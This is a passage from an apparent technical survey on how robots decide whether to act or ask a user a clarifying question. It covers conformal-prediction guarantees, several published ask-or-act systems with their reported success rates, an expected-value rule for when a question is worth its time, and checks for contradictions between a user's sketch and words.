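The correct option will be in the set at least 85% of the time if new scenarios resemble the examples. Ren, Dixit and colleagues made the threshold slightly stricter so that this would hold for 99% of possible example sets. The guarantee is an average over scenarios, though. If the model did well on the examples and q was only 0.55, the threshold would be 0.45. The robot would then go to the left orange without asking, with an even chance of being wrong, and the overall error rate could still be within the limit.

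On a real arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, KnowNo completed 74% of trials, close to its target of 75%, but asked at least one question in 92% of them. Without help, the robot completed 38%. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot asked for help in 67% of trials and completed 76%, compared with 51% without help. It chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, above its target of 85%, but sometimes failed to carry the plan out. The guarantee assumes that the robot identifies objects correctly and carries out its plans successfully, and that the person answers truthfully.

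### Later systems that ask

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system samples several movements from the policy, predicts the outcome of each with a world model, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model compares the descriptions with the instruction. If conformal prediction leaves one acceptable movement, the robot performs it, and if it leaves several, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to demonstrate the skill. The team reports a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over methods that used the model's uncorrected confidence.

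Other work looks for uncertainty in the VLA itself. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the probabilities of the policy's action tokens to predict when the policy needs help, and *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for requesting an expert based on whether whole tasks succeed. These signals may not reveal a misunderstood goal. As Yuan and colleagues point out, a policy can be uncertain about its movements because there are many good ways to grasp a cup. A policy that ignores the sketch could also move to the wrong place with high confidence.

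In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model to talk with the user before the robot moves. Given "Put the fruit on the plate" and several fruits, it asks questions until it can write a clear instruction, then signals the robot to act or to refuse. The system succeeded in 82.7% of runs over 11 real tasks. π0 succeeded in 79.1% when it received the clear instruction from the start, so the conversation apparently lowered the success rate only slightly, if at all.

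When Lin, Zhu and colleagues trained the conversational model along with the parts that produce movement, it completely lost the ability to ask questions, so they had to freeze it and train only the movement parts. A VLA that started from a capable vision-language model may have lost similar abilities during robot training, which may help explain why the reminder to check premises did so little in ConflictVLA-Bench.

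Two systems ask questions after combining words with a gesture. *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) tested 90 spoken requests in a mock home with 114 mapped objects. The robot multiplies probabilities from the description, the pointing direction and the Japanese word for "this" or "that", which indicates whether the object is near the speaker, near the listener or far from both. GPT-4o then identifies the object or asks one question.

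Asking questions raised the robot's success rate from 36% to 53%, and from 13% to 37% for requests as vague as "Bring me that". People in the robot's position scored 86% without questions and 98% with them. Part of the gap between the robot and people came from poor questions. GPT-4o repeatedly asked what the object was used for, which doesn't help much if the room contains several cups.

*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) chooses questions by how well they separate the remaining options. In 100 test scenes, the system identified the correct object 83% of the time from words and pointing together, 46% from words alone and 51% from pointing alone. In one run with several bottles, the two leading candidates had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41, and the robot asked a question. Over 24 runs, allowing a question raised the rate of successful plans from 83.3% to 91.7%, a difference of only two runs.

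### When a question is worth its cost

Lu and colleagues base the decision on expected value instead of a fixed threshold. If a correct result is worth 1 and a question costs c on the same scale, then

value of acting = probability of the most likely goal

value of asking = Σ P(answer) × (probability of the most likely goal after that answer) − c,

and the robot asks when the second value is higher.

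With beliefs of 0.50, 0.07 and 0.43, a robot that acts at once goes to the left orange and has a 50% chance of error. If it asks "Which fruit do you mean?" and the answer is always clear and correct, its chance of success rises from 0.50 to 1, so asking is better if c is below 0.50. If an error wastes a minute of the user's time, asking is better as long as it takes the user less than 30 seconds.

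A yes-or-no question is worth slightly less. After a yes to "Do you mean the pear?", the robot knows the goal; after a no, the left orange is the best choice, with a probability of 0.50 / 0.57, or about 0.88. The overall probability of success is 0.43 + 0.50 = 0.93, so the question is worth asking if c is below 0.43, or about 26 seconds. "Do you mean the right orange?" would be worth only 0.07, or about four seconds. Lu and colleagues' system would set the limit for the pear question at 0.46, because it first discards unlikely options once the others add up to at least 90%.

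These limits assume that the robot understands the answer, which is doubtful here because a poor microphone caused the uncertainty. If it misheard one answer in ten to the open question, the limit would fall from 0.50 to 0.40. Letting the user answer in another modality would be safer. *Robi Butler* (2024), a household robot that people control remotely, does this when it finds several matching objects. It asks "Which one are you referring to?" and waits for the user to select one with a gesture.

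The same calculation for the earlier fruit examples exposes a problem:

| Prompt | Beliefs (left orange, right orange, pear) | Chance of error from acting | Longest worthwhile question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory, poor microphone | 0.50, 0.07, 0.43 | 0.50 | 30 seconds |
| Contradictory, reliable words | 0.16, 0.02, 0.82 | 0.18 | 11 seconds |
| Words and sketch agree | 0.83, 0.12, 0.05 | 0.17 | 10 seconds |

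With reliable words, the rule barely distinguishes the contradictory prompt from the consistent one, just as entropy did earlier.

### Comparing the sketch with the words

To notice contradictions, a robot therefore needs to compare the messages before it combines them. No published robot system appears to do this for a user's sketch or goal image and the accompanying words. The systems that combine speech with pointing compute a joint probability without first comparing the two. Lu and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes the words won't badly distort the evidence from the gesture.

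*COMMET* (2025) uses a model to check speech and the camera image against the robot's current step, then name the type of conflict and the reason for it. But the conflicts it detects are events such as a missing object or a person interrupting the robot, not contradictions within one request.

A program could check for contradictions using the ratio from the first fruit example, which fell below 1 when the words and sketch disagreed. It could also turn the sentence into one region and the sketch into another, then use the set operations from CompCPZ to test whether they overlap. If they don't, no placement satisfies both, and the robot could ask, "You said the pear but drew the orange. Which did you mean?"

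Rough drawings would cause false alarms. Suppose 2% of prompts are contradictory, and the check catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the consistent ones. Only 27% of its questions would then concern a real contradiction, so the user would answer about 3.7 questions for each real contradiction caught. At five seconds a question, that takes about 19 seconds. If the robot would otherwise have chosen wrongly in half of these cases, and each wrong choice wastes a minute, catching a contradiction saves 30 seconds on average, so the check is worth having. At ten seconds a question, the user would spend about 37 seconds answering, which is more than the check saves.
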